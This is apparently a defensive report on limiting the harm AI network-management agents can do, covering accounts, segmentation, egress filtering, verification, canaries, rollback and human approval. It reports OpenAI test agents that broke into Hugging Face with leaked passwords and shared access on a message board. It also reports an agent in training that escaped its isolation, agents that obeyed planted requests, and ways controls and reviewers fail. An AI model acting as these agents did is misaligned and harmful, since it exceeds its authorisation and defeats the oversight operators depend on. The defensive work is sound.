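| Data taken | Internal credentials, four collections of source code and a few datasets related to the tests | Personal information about some 67,000 people in one campaign |
| Detection | Hugging Face noticed within days, OpenAI about a week later | Noisy traffic, but little time to respond |

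The two groups' speeds cannot be compared, because the FBI and OpenAI started timing at different points and stopped at different levels of access. In both groups, the agents moved too quickly for a defence that relies on someone reading alerts the next morning.

Most of the entry points were weaknesses that defenders have known about for years. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, but they also relied on passwords that people had left in public. The ARTEX attackers benefited from missing multifactor authentication and forgotten portals. Correcting these known weaknesses would have helped against either group.

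The damage differed because the attackers had different goals. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test and took data related to it, though they could have taken much more. Criminals looked for data they could sell. This is limited reassurance about intrusions that nobody ordered, since an agent with a different task might have a reason to change or delete something. For example, an agent that has to restore a data feed would look for a setting to change.

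The evidence about the two groups also differs in quality. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions and much of their reasoning, so outsiders know the motive and hour of many steps. Investigators of ARTEX rely mostly on traces left on victims' systems and on a few captured consoles. Deliberate attacks are probably heavily underreported, because attackers have no reason to publish technical accounts.

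### Agents with a legitimate administrator's account

None of the cases above involves an agent that a company used to run its network. OpenAI's agents were being tested, and intruders used the ARTEX agents. The cases are still relevant to network-management agents, although defenders would face a different problem if the agent had a legitimate account.

If the agent at the 200-device company misused its account inside the company, there might be no break-in, malicious dataset or stolen password to detect.

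A network-management agent's normal work would also hide the early signs of an intrusion. OpenAI's staff dismissed the 27 June alert about a scan of the internal network because they knew which test had caused it. A network-management agent may scan the network every night to update its inventory, so staff would have even more reason to dismiss such an alert, usually correctly.

Separate agents that a provider runs for its 80 customers could also pass information to each other, as the agents on the message board did. Even without a direct connection, they may share a ticket system, a store of past repairs or a server for software updates. If one agent writes a customer's router password in a repair note, every other agent that reads the notes can see it without exploiting a flaw. The first agents on Artifactory's message board did not need to exploit a flaw either, because they used the login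 that OpenAI had given them.

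## Security measures: identity, permissions and network isolation

Account permissions and network isolation reduce the number of devices that an agent's bad choices can affect. For example, an agent that finds a router password in a shared repair note can do little with it if the agent's account can't log in to that router and its machine can't connect to it. These limits work whether the agent has made a mistake, believed a false log entry, obeyed a dishonest administrator or started an intrusion by itself, provided the agent can't change them.

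Two sets of official guidance from 2026 recommend limits of this kind for AI agents in general. Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. One of the six, the UK's NCSC, published interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

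### One request, step by step

In the earlier example, the agent traced the restarts of the warehouse's 20 access points to last night's change on their switch. It now has to restore the settings the switch had before that change.

The agent first proves its identity with its own account, "warehouse-agent", and a private key that it shares with no person or other agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it. A separate identity lets investigators tell the agent's commands from an engineer's, and staff can close the agent's account without locking out anyone else. By contrast, many of OpenAI's test agents shared one login on the Artifactory server.

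A credential service then issues a credential that works only on this switch and expires after 15 minutes. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC suggests a proxy, a program that passes requests on, could add the credential to each request so that the agent never needs to see it. An attacker who tricked the agent into revealing everything it had read would then not get the credential. However, a short lifetime does little to prevent fast damage. For example, Railway's API deleted PocketOS's volume in nine seconds.

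Next, a program outside the model compares the request with the company's rules. One rule might allow warehouse-agent to restore port settings on warehouse switches while a repair ticket is open. The agent's arguments do not affect the decision. This program is simpler than the gate that Bilal and colleagues propose, which also checks whether the change itself is safe. The six agencies want this check on every request, because an earlier approval can go out of date. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a component of a customer-support agent, which keeps using permissions it received at startup.

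The agent has no command line and must use a restricted tool, such as the function `restore_port(switch, port, saved_version)`. The function accepts only warehouse switches and saved configurations, and it writes the device command itself. Free-form commands are much harder to check because an attacker can express the same action in many ways. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested 15 families of ways to disguise a command, including alternative names for a protected file.

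The switch then makes its own check. Before running each command, many network devices can query a central login server over TACACS+, the protocol whose traffic the Salt Typhoon attackers recorded. The server might let warehouse-agent change port settings but not create accounts, mirror traffic or connect onward to another device. This check still applies if the agent bypasses the tool and connects to the switch directly. But operators often configure devices to fall back on local passwords when the login server doesn't respond, so that an outage can't lock out staff. An agent that could cut off the login server might trigger this fallback.

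The proxy, the policy program and the switch each send a record to a log server on which the agent has no account. An investigator can compare the three records to find a command that reached the switch without passing the policy check. The six agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. But even a log that the agent can't edit may be incomplete. When Jing let several programs write to one log at the same time, 9.7% of the records disappeared with two programs and 31.3% with eight.

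These controls add little protection if one account administers them all. If the company's agent could administer the login server, for example, it could give itself any permission it lacked.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

A company might write "never change devices outside the warehouse" in the agent's prompt, but this instruction fails whenever the model loses track of it, misinterprets it or doesn't follow it. A login server rule that denies the agent access to those devices still applies in all three cases.

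Jing tested how well three models, including Claude Opus 5, enforce an instruction that every dangerous action needs explicit approval. Each model judged the same 150 proposed operations five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and permitted every dangerous operation, while the other two required confirmation even for some legitimate deletions. Repeated judgements of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

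The models were judging written cases, so these figures don't measure how often working agents cause harm. A clearer definition of "approval" would probably have helped, but an agent can still lose a clear instruction. Turner reports the NCSC's warning that an agent on a long task may drop important constraints when it compresses its earlier text to make room. The NCSC advises, "do not rely on prompting alone".

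OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, takes the same position. According to Jing, its verification standard for AI requires application code or a policy program, rather than the model, to decide what an agent may access. OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents also separates tool misuse from identity and privilege abuse. At the 200-device company, an agent that is allowed to disable ports misuses a tool if it disables the wrong one. If it logs in to the supplier's router with a password it found, it abuses a privilege. Narrowing what the tool can do helps prevent the port error, while preventing the login requires better control of credentials and connections.

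### The 200-device company with smaller accounts

The principle of least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its current task needs. Suppose the head office has 110 of the company's devices, the factory 50 and the warehouse 40. Each site has its own internet connection, and the factory also has the VPN to its supplier, so the company has four outside links.

| Account | Devices it can change | Outside links it can change |
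|---|---|---|
| One account for everything | 200 | 4 |
| Head office only | 110 | 1 |
| Factory only | 50 | 2 |
| Warehouse only | 40 | 1 |
| Repair of one warehouse switch | 1 | 0 |

With the warehouse account, the agent can change 80% fewer devices than before and can't access the supplier's VPN. But the three site accounts together still cover 200 devices and four links, so the split doesn't limit an agent that holds all three at once. The company needs either a separate agent for each site or a credential service that issues one site's account at a time. It also has to restrict the agent's account on the controller, because the controller can send settings to every site.

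The repair account is riskier than the last row suggests. All 20 access points depend on that switch, so an agent that can change only the switch can still disconnect 21 devices. An account that can change only the warehouse's main router could cut off the whole site. A company therefore has to count both the devices each account can change and the devices that depend on them.

Read access needs limits too. If all 200 devices share one monitoring password, a single configuration file from the warehouse also exposes the password for the other two sites. The company should give each site its own passwords and remove passwords from configuration files before the agent reads the files.

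The same split matters even more for the provider with 80 such customers, because using a separate account for each customer reduces the exposure from 16,000 devices and 320 outside links to 200 devices and four links.

### Segmentation and egress filtering

Segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks traffic between them unless a rule allows it. This can stop an agent from reaching a login page, whereas accounts limit what it can do after it gets there. The company could put its devices' management interfaces on a separate network and let the warehouse agent's machine contact only the warehouse's 40 interfaces and the servers that check and record its requests. If the agent then found the factory router's password, the network would still block its attempt to log in.

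The agent could still try to reach the factory router indirectly, by logging in to a warehouse switch and connecting from there, much as the Salt Typhoon attackers moved from router to router. The company therefore has to block connections between the two sites' management interfaces as well. A network-management agent could also undo the segmentation, which consists largely of firewall rules, because changing those rules is part of its job. Someone else has to control the firewall around the management network, even if the agent runs all the others.

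Egress filtering restricts which outside addresses a system may contact. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out the NCSC's four levels:

- **Level 1:** The agent can contact any address on the internet.
- **Level 2:** It can contact only approved destinations.
- **Level 3:** It can contact only the service that runs its AI model.
- **Level 4:** It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the isolated environment.

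Heaton argues that even a read-only agent needs such a filter. If the agent reads both private data and text from outsiders, an attacker can tell it to put the data into a web address and request that address. He says level 2 blocks this attack, but an approved destination can pass data on, as the Artifactory server did for OpenAI's agents. Level 3 still lets the agent send extracts from the company's configurations to the model's developer. Level 4 keeps those extracts inside the company, but the company then has to run the model itself, without the developer's monitoring.

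A filter on the agent's own machine is not enough, because the agent could instruct a router to send the data instead. The company can also add a rule at each internet connection that blocks traffic from the network devices' own addresses, except for a few necessary services such as software updates.

Such rules can cause outages if they block a connection that nobody knew the company needed. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, wants research on whether AI can prove from traffic logs that an organisation knows every route its clients use, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Until that is possible, a company will have to watch its traffic for a while before blocking anything, and may still miss a connection that occurs once a year.

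### Separate agents and unusual connections

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend dividing work among agents with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the warehouse, the reader would examine logs and configurations but have no tools for changing anything. The actuator could change the switch, but it would receive only a device, a port and a saved version from the reader, and would never read the logs itself. A sentence that an attacker planted in a failed login would then reach only the reader, which can't act on it.

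If the reader is deceived, it can still request a harmful change that fits the form, such as a return to a version with a known flaw. The division therefore only limits the attacker to permitted commands. Removing outsiders' text before it reaches the reader, as AIOpsShield does, would reduce the remaining risk.

Separate accounts also help staff detect unusual behaviour. Cunningham (2026), in *AI Agents*, points out that a company can monitor an agent's behaviour independently only if its actions can be distinguished from those of human or service accounts. Her employer, Darktrace, sells such monitoring. Darktrace describes an ARTEX intrusion in which the attacker listed keys across a customer's cloud services, changed firewall rules and ran scripts, and only the combination of these actions pointed to an attack. The same combination would be a poor sign of an attack in the case of a network-management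 agent, because its ordinary work might include all of these actions.

Segmentation produces a clearer signal because the warehouse agent has no reason to contact a factory router, so even one blocked attempt is worth investigating. To catch an agent that uses passwords it finds, the company could also plant a false password in a configuration file and raise an alarm whenever anyone tries it.

Detection often comes too late to prevent harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a warning that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. After incidents with AI models under test, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on after-the-fact detection alone "will not be enough". The NCSC suggests running agents only in office hours at first. It also wants organisations to be able to stop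 an agent immediately by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. However, stopping a network-management agent halfway through a change may leave devices with inconsistent settings.

### The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario. The last column of the table below applies each category to the 200-device company.

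| Category | The agencies' scenario | On the company's network |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's broad access to approve payments | A log-search tool gives an attacker administrator access to all three sites |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old permissions in a poorly divided system | An agent can still change the warehouse switch after its repair ticket closes |
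| Behaviour | A software-update agent also deletes firewall logs because a user's request included it | An agent stops security updates so that devices never restart |
| Structural | Agents pass unclear tasks around until the system is overloaded, then choose a malicious tool | One agent's false diagnosis leads others to reroute traffic |
| Accountability | Several agents approve a wrong payment and nobody can tell which one erred | Three agents contribute to a firewall rule and the logs don't show why |

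The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They link this caution to immature standards and tests. Taken literally, their advice rules out giving an agent an administrator account on 200 devices, and probably rules out any agent that changes firewall rules. Many companies already go beyond this advice, if Cisco's survey is right that about half use agents that take corrective action in production. However, the agencies also recommend introducing agents in phases and gradually increasing their access and autonomy.

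It is also hard to know which network tasks are low-risk. According to ITPro, Chismon thinks researchers still need ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are in fact low-risk. For example, the router work that led to the FAA's outage had seemed routine.

These recommendations are expert judgement, and the joint guidance gives no figures for how much any control reduces harm. For unique identities, short-lived credentials and protected logs, the agencies can draw on long experience with people and ordinary software, which is relevant to agents because a stolen password works the same way whoever steals it. Some of their other recommendations have less support. For example, they suggest "reputation and trust scoring" for agents but cite no evidence that such a score predicts what an agent will do next.

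### Experiments with permission limits

Agents with powerful permissions often use them for an attacker when no external control stops them. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 122 tools for cloud systems, databases, files and personal data. They planted malicious requests, each with a plausible reason, in the material the agents read. Across 4,000 attacks on GPT-5 and three other models, the agents carried out the attacker's request 84.8% of the time. When GPT-5 made a full plan before acting, the success rate of attacks meant to disrupt infrastructure fell from 90.2% to 68.2%. The experiment included no external limits, so it did not test how much they would reduce these rates.

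Jing tested security controls in 313 cases involving operating system commands. Without controls, 98.3% of the attacks succeeded. A policy program and checks on approved files reduced this to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, in which the operating system itself restricts what a program can touch, reduced it further to 7.7%. On a network, the device's own command authorisation and segmentation would play a similar role, though Jing did not test them.

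The result needs confirmation because Jing designed both the controls and the attacks, and ran the full test against a model of the sandbox's behaviour. A rerun of 66 attacks against the real sandbox gave almost the same overall rate, 7.6%, but many individual attacks had different outcomes.

Other experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, according to *AgentCap* (2026), which presents another permission check. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports the most severe of these tests, which treats the model as already under the attacker's control. Harmful tool calls were inserted directly, so the model's own resistance did not affect the results. Still, 18 of 609 attacks (about 3%) succeeded.

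*SecureClaw* (2026) puts its check in the program that carries out the agent's actions. Four of 629 attacks succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark, and none succeeded on ASB. Data was harder to protect than actions, since private information leaked in 16 of 496 attacked cases on a third benchmark.

These results agree with the test by Shayoni and colleagues, in which a gate stopped all 240 attacks on simulated network tasks. Checks outside the model clearly reduce the success of known attacks. None of these experiments compared a broad administrator account with a narrow one on real routers, so the table of 200 devices above shows only exposure. How much harm the narrower accounts would prevent has not been measured.

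### The cost in usefulness

An agent with narrow permissions will sometimes fail to do legitimate work. Jing's controls refused 11.1% of legitimate operations. If the 200-device company's agent attempted 100 legitimate changes a month, engineers would have to handle about 11 refusals.

*APPA* (2026) reports a larger drop in task completion with its system, which restricts where an agent may send information. None of 720 attacks on the system succeeded, but the agents completed only 64.2% to 76.7% of their tasks. Comparison versions with open policies completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded.

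Good design can recover some of the lost usefulness. When APPA blocks an action, it gives the agent a permitted plan for continuing. Without these plans, one agent's completion rate on a benchmark of office work fell to 35.0%. Removing them made the agent no safer, because no attack had succeeded with them. On ASB, *SecureClaw* kept 88.9% of the agent's usefulness under attack, so the loss depends heavily on the tasks and the system.

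Narrow accounts cause the most difficulty during a large outage. If a routing fault disconnects the factory from the warehouse, each site's agent can repair only its own end. The company can keep a broader emergency credential for an engineer to release, but releasing it takes time. Facebook accepted a similar delay for the sake of its physical security.

### Permitted actions that combine into harm

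An agent with narrow permissions can still do harm by combining permitted actions. For example, if the head-office agent is allowed to mirror a port for troubleshooting and to switch on an unused network socket, it can do both and send a copy of the payment traffic to a socket in the visitors' room. The six agencies warn that agents may chain tools in unexpected ways and turn minor errors into major ones.

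An agent with fewer permissions can perform far fewer sequences of actions. With 30 permitted actions, it can perform 27,000 different sequences of three, but with five it can perform only 125. Most companies would not check even 125 sequences by hand, and each action can also have many different targets.

A policy program can catch some dangerous combinations of commands if it checks more than the current request. It could block any combination that would let payment traffic leave through a socket in a public area. It could also limit how many times an agent repeats an action, so that an agent allowed to disable one faulty port can't disable 20 in a row. Both rules require someone to anticipate the danger.

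### Isolation that fails

Skilled organisations have misconfigured their isolation, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face intrusion and AISI did on its hardest cyber range. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got past a control meant to keep it off the internet, according to the Press Trust of India. These cases don't show how often isolation fails in ordinary companies, which may have simpler systems but also fewer specialists.

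The NCSC recommends using several layers of isolation and checking their configuration regularly. If two layers each had a gap in one network out of 20, and the gaps were independent, both layers would have a gap in only one network out of 400. The gaps are not independent if both layers rely on the same login server or the same engineer's diagram.

Reviewing the design of security controls is a weak way to check them. Jing found four defects in his own controls by running attacks against them and none by reviewing the design. One early version checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run, so an agent could swap the file after approval.

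The 200-device company can run such tests cheaply. An engineer uses the agent's machine and credentials to try to log in to a factory router, contact an unapproved outside address and delete a log entry. Every attempt should fail, and the company should repeat the test after each change to the firewalls or the login server. The test will reveal forgotten rules and excess permissions, but not previously unknown flaws such as those that OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory.

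## Security measures: testing changes, approval, rollback and recovery

An agent whose account has limited permissions can still take a harmful action that those permissions allow. A company can catch or undo some of these actions by checking each change before it takes effect, trying it on a small part of the network, and keeping a way to reverse it. Engineers developed these measures for changes made by people and scripts long before AI agents, and most experience with the measures comes from those changes.

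### A firewall rule and its proof

The 200-device company is installing new card terminals at its three sites. Each site's firewall needs a new rule so that the terminals can reach the payment servers at the head office. At the warehouse, the terminals use the 256 addresses that begin with 10.20.8, and the guest wireless network uses the 256 that begin with 10.20.9.

The agent drafts this rule for the warehouse:

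`permit tcp 10.20.8.0/23 to 10.10.1.0/28 port 443`

The rule admits encrypted web connections from one group of addresses to the payment servers. The number after each slash sets the size of the group. `/24` would cover the 256 terminal addresses, but the rule uses `/23`, which covers 512 and includes the guests. Because `/23` is a valid size, the rule passes a syntax check, and the firewall would accept it without a warning.

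The next check is network verification, in which a program calculates from the configurations what the network would do with every possible packet. The program can't try the packets one by one, because a firewall like this one looks at two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol, which together take up 104 bits and allow about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. But the firewall handles most of them alike, so the program can work with large sets of packets.

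To check the invariant "guests cannot reach the payment servers", the verifier starts with all packets from guest addresses to those servers. It passes this set through a model of each device on the route and removes the packets that the device would drop. No packets were left under the old rules, but the draft lets through connections to port 443, so the verifier rejects the draft and reports an example, such as a packet from 10.20.9.17 to 10.10.1.5. The agent changes `/23` to `/24`, and the final set is empty again. This shows that no guest packet in the model can reach the payment servers, whereas a test with a few sample packets could have missed the error.

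Bilal and colleagues describe four properties that such programs commonly check.

| Property | Meaning | Example at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Traffic from A arrives at B | Card terminals can reach the payment servers |
| Isolation | Traffic from A never arrives at B | Guests cannot reach the payment servers |
| Waypointing | Traffic from A to B passes through C | The supplier's traffic passes through the factory firewall |
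| Loop freedom | No packet returns to a device it has already passed | Traffic between the sites does not circulate |

Every invariant must also hold throughout the change. For example, a firewall might delete its old list of rules before loading the new one. On some equipment an empty list admits all traffic, so guests could briefly reach the payment servers even though the old and new lists both block them.

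### What the proof leaves out

The invariant itself may be wrong. Suppose warehouse staff set up a second guest network, with addresses that begin with 10.20.12, and nobody updated the inventory. The verifier then proves that the old guest network is isolated but never examines the new one. Bilal and colleagues propose a test for incomplete requirements that needs at least two different drafts. If two drafts pass every check but would send some traffic along different paths, the agent must ask the operator which one is right.

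The equipment may also behave differently from the model. Asadli and colleagues note that models of complex networks are limited and sometimes inaccurate, and that analysis of configuration files alone can't diagnose temporary faults or poor performance. If a software fault makes the firewall ignore port numbers, it admits traffic it should block, even though the proof is correct.

Running the change on a copy of the network can expose some of these faults. The system in *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) builds such a copy, applies the draft, and checks whether the routers connect to their neighbours and whether selected machines can reach each other. If a check fails, the language model receives a report and tries again. A copy that runs the manufacturer's own software can reveal faults that a verifier's model of the network omits, but it tests only selected connections,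 while the verifier checks all of them.

A change can also be harmful without breaking any stated rule. Suppose the agent lets the payment servers contact any address on the internet so that they can download updates. Payments still work and the change violates no invariant, but an intruder on one of those servers can now easily send card data out. Batfish, the verifier in the repair benchmark, can also compare two configurations and list the traffic they treat differently. A reviewer who sees "payment servers to the whole internet" on that list can object to the change.

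### Canary, timed commit and rollback

The company now installs the corrected rule as a canary at one site, the warehouse, which is its smallest. It decides in advance what to measure and for how long. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that every canary have an explicit stopping condition and a person or program with the authority to stop it. It also treats any version altered during the trial as a new candidate. The paper is about agents that modify themselves, but its advice also suits a firewall rule. If the agent edits the rule during the trial, the edited version goes back to the verifier.

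The canary needs a test that should succeed and one that should fail. In the first, a terminal makes a trial payment. In the second, a laptop on the guest wireless network tries to connect to the payment servers. Without the second test, a change that exposed the payment servers to the guest network could pass.

The results must also come from the right device at the right time. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) presents a prototype that accepts a job as complete only on evidence collected after the change. It checks for stale evidence and evidence from the wrong source. A second language model looks for visible defects that the fixed checks don't cover.

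The firewall installs the rule with a timed commit. It saves its current configuration, applies the new one, and restores the saved version if no confirmation arrives before a timer runs out. On Juniper routers the command is `commit confirmed`, and the default wait is ten minutes. The timer runs on the device, so it works even if the change has cut off the agent. The confirmation should come from the testing program, because an agent that misreads the tests could confirm a bad change. Without such tests, a timed commit protects only against lost contact, because a rule that opens a hole in the firewall leaves the administrator connected and able to confirm it.

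After the confirmation, a monitoring program watches the site and reverses the change if failed payments exceed a limit. If the warehouse has no trouble for a day, the company installs the rule at the factory and then at the head office, using a timed commit at each.

Rollback becomes harder as other changes accumulate. If the company installs the rule on Monday and an engineer blocks an infected machine on Tuesday, restoring the whole configuration file from Monday would unblock the machine. The company should remove only the faulty rule, then verify the result as it would for any other change.

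An attacker can use a rollback to make a system less secure. In the experiments with false diagnoses, planted text led agents to return programs to versions with known security flaws. In their paper on optical networks, Zhang and colleagues propose rolling back only to a previously validated configuration, though they don't test this. The validation also has to be recent, because researchers may have found a flaw in the old version after it was validated.

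### Out-of-band access and protected backups

If rollback fails, engineers need another way to reach the devices. The company could connect the main router at each site to a modem on the mobile phone network. This out-of-band access must not rely on the company's own name servers, login server or internet connections. Facebook's out-of-band access was down during its 2021 outage. The company can test its out-of-band access by disconnecting a site's main link at a quiet hour. The agent should have no account on the emergency route, so that its mistakes can't disable both that route and the main network.

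The engineer who gets in also needs a good configuration to restore. The company should keep its backups in a store where the agent can add new versions but can't change or delete old ones, and a different administrator should control that store. PocketOS recovered its data only because Railway kept separate backups elsewhere.

The store also has to keep versions for long enough. If it holds only the last seven nightly copies, a harmful rule that nobody notices for a week will be in all of them. The agent shouldn't be able to read the whole archive, because old configurations contain passwords. A backup is unproven until someone has loaded it onto a spare device and checked that the device works.

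### The assurance contract

Bilal and colleagues combine these duties in what they call an operational assurance contract. For autonomy level k, they write it as

C(k) = (T, R, G, U, B)

and each level has its own version of the five parts. The last column below applies them to the firewall rule.

| Part | What it specifies | For the firewall rule |
|---|---|---|
| T: tools | What the agent may read, propose and execute | Read the rules, draft one, install a checked rule |
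| R: required evidence | What the agent must collect first | Current rules, address list, repair or installation ticket |
| G: gates | Checks that the agent can't bypass | Policy and invariant checks |
| U: rollout and audit | Stages, rollback and records | Warehouse first, timed commit, signed record |
| B: budgets | Limits on cost, time, uncertainty and risk | A fixed number of queries, then a call to an engineer |

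An agent fulfils the contract only if its record shows that it met all five parts. A change that works can still breach the contract, for example if the agent installed it at all three sites at once or never read the current rules. Checking all five parts is useful because a shortcut that worked once may cause an outage the next time.

Bilal and colleagues propose the contract but don't claim it has been shown to work at every level. Among the 13 operational systems in their survey, the evidence was weaker for agents with more authority to act. Six of the eight systems that only read or diagnose had evidence from production, but only one of the five that can propose or make changes had evidence from an operational case. None of the 13 had an independently assessed rollback mechanism.

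Bilal and colleagues call this a capability-assurance gap and present it as a qualitative judgement. The numbers are small, and the team did not have two people independently screen and classify each study. Still, the gap is where a company most needs evidence, because a failed rollback matters only when an agent can change something.

### Two checks on 1,000 changes

Nobody has measured how many harmful changes get through all the checks, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 changes and 20 of them are harmful. Verification stops 90% of these, which leaves two. The canary stops 90% of the rest, which leaves an average of 0.2. The company can expect one harmful change to reach the whole network for every 5,000 drafts.

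The network benchmarks can't supply the true figure in place of the 2%, because none of them reports what share of changes did damage.

The calculation also depends on the canary catching 90% of the particular faults that verification missed. Let m be the share of those faults that the canary misses too. The expected number of harmful deployments is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × m = 2m

| Share that the canary also misses (m) | Harmful deployments per 1,000 drafts |
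|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 2 |

If both checks miss the same faults, the canary adds nothing and the result is ten times worse. This can happen with the forgotten guest network. The verifier checks only the guest addresses in the inventory. If the canary program also takes its test addresses from the inventory, it sends its test traffic from the old network and reports that guests can't get through. Both checks then pass because the forgotten network is missing from the inventory. A person who walks around the warehouse with a laptop and joins every guest network that appears would not depend on the inventory.

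Canaries can also miss faults that depend on time or place, as Microsoft's gradual rollout missed the defect in its gateway fix. At the 200-device company, a trial at the warehouse can't reveal a fault that occurs only with the factory's VPN.

Even a successful canary allows some harm before it stops a change. In the example, two harmful changes reach the warehouse, and the canary stops an average of 1.8 of them there. If one of these disconnects the terminals, the warehouse loses a few minutes of card payments. A change that exposes the payment servers for that long may give a thief enough time to steal data from them.

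### Missed and false rollbacks

A company also needs to know whether its automatic rollback responds to the right changes. Bilal and colleagues describe an illustrative test in which a firewall change is installed 40 times on an imitation network. Testers plant a fault in 20 of the installations and leave the other 20 healthy. The agent may make up to 12 queries, and the network must recover within 60 seconds. The results are made up to explain the method.

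| Trial installations | Rolled back | Not rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with a planted fault | 18 | 2 missed |
| 20 healthy | 2 false | 18 |

The system rolled back 90% of the faulty changes and 10% of the healthy ones. The overall rollback rate of 50% doesn't show whether the system can tell faulty changes from healthy ones, because a system that rolled back at random could have the same rate. Testers also have to record whether each rollback finished and how long it took, since a rollback that starts promptly and then fails leaves the site in an unknown state.

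The canary caught 18 of 20 faulty trials, but with so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%. False rollbacks may be the larger problem in daily use, because most real changes are harmless. In the example with 1,000 drafts, suppose verification passes all 980 harmless changes and the two harmful ones it missed. At the rates in this test, the canary would wrongly reverse 98 harmless changes and correctly reverse 1.8 harmful ones on average, so about one rollback in 55 would be justified. Engineers who investigate dozens of false alarms for each real fault may start to override the system, or raise its limits until it catches very little.

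### Human approval

Amazon responded to its AWS interruption by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. The benefit of this review depends on whether reviewers can recognise a bad action.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared live review of an agent's actions with rules written in advance, in a randomised experiment with agents that tried to go beyond their task. Participants who reviewed actions as the agent worked approved 96 of the 238 excessive actions they saw (40.3%). In an initial sample of 94 people, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than live review (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). The approval rate comes from an exploratory analysis, and engineers who know their own firewall might do better or worse than these participants.

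Too many approval requests can exhaust a reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks for five approvals a day with one that asks for 500. A harmful action late in the list of 500 is likely to be approved because the reviewer has stopped reading, so the system that asks more often can be less safe. These numbers are illustrative, but reports from users are consistent with this effect.

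*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because it would otherwise have prompted them hundreds of times in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, someone who approves the command `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains. Similarly, a network engineer who approves "apply template 14 to all sites" approves whatever is in the template. The reports don't show how often review prevented harm, because users have little to report when an accident is prevented.

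A long record of approvals can also create misplaced trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Even 200 approvals in a row don't prove that the agent can work alone. Bilal and colleagues add that junior staff may find plausible errors harder to detect, and that anyone may lose track of the system after a long period without failures. Their survey includes 28 studies of language models, but none was mainly a long-term study of the people who work with such agents.

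A company could test how well its reviewers catch faulty changes by occasionally adding a proposal with a known fault and blocking its execution even if they approve it. The share of these proposals they reject would be a better measure than the number of approvals in the log.

The usual response to approval fatigue is to ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their answers to a US government consultation. In the same consultation, Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. At ten minutes per review, cutting 1,000 reviews to 50 would reduce the work from about 167 hours, roughly a month for one engineer, to just over eight.

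The company then has to choose the 50. Bilal and colleagues suggest a score for each change:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Coverage is how much of the lines and behaviour affected by the change the tests exercise. The company sets the weights α, β and γ, and changes that score above a chosen limit would go to a person. The formula makes the reasons for a decision visible, but the weights are guesses until someone compares the scores with real outcomes.

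Another approach is to require approval only for irreversible actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, so that people don't treat all actions of one type as equally risky. Such a prompt would have helped at PocketOS if it had shown that the deletion was immediate. According to the Singapore report, Google DeepMind expects attackers to hide harmful requests among many others, which is harder when there are fewer requests.

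Reversibility is a poor guide, however, if the company considers only whether the command can be undone. An engineer can delete a firewall rule in seconds, but that does not bring back data that left the network while the rule was in place. A person should therefore approve any change that opens a path to the payment servers, even if the change is easy to undo.

### What rollback cannot undo

Suppose the original draft had been on the warehouse firewall for 40 minutes, and in that time a guest had found the payment servers, used a known flaw to get into one and copied 5,000 card records. Removing the rule would block guests again without interrupting payments, so every invariant would hold, but the thief would still have the records.

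Rollback can restore the configuration, because the company has an earlier copy, but it can't undo effects outside the system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* makes the same distinction and calls for "compensating-action procedures" where an agent's tools can have serious effects of this kind. In this case, the company would have to replace the passwords and keys on the server, ask the banks to cancel the cards and tell the people affected.

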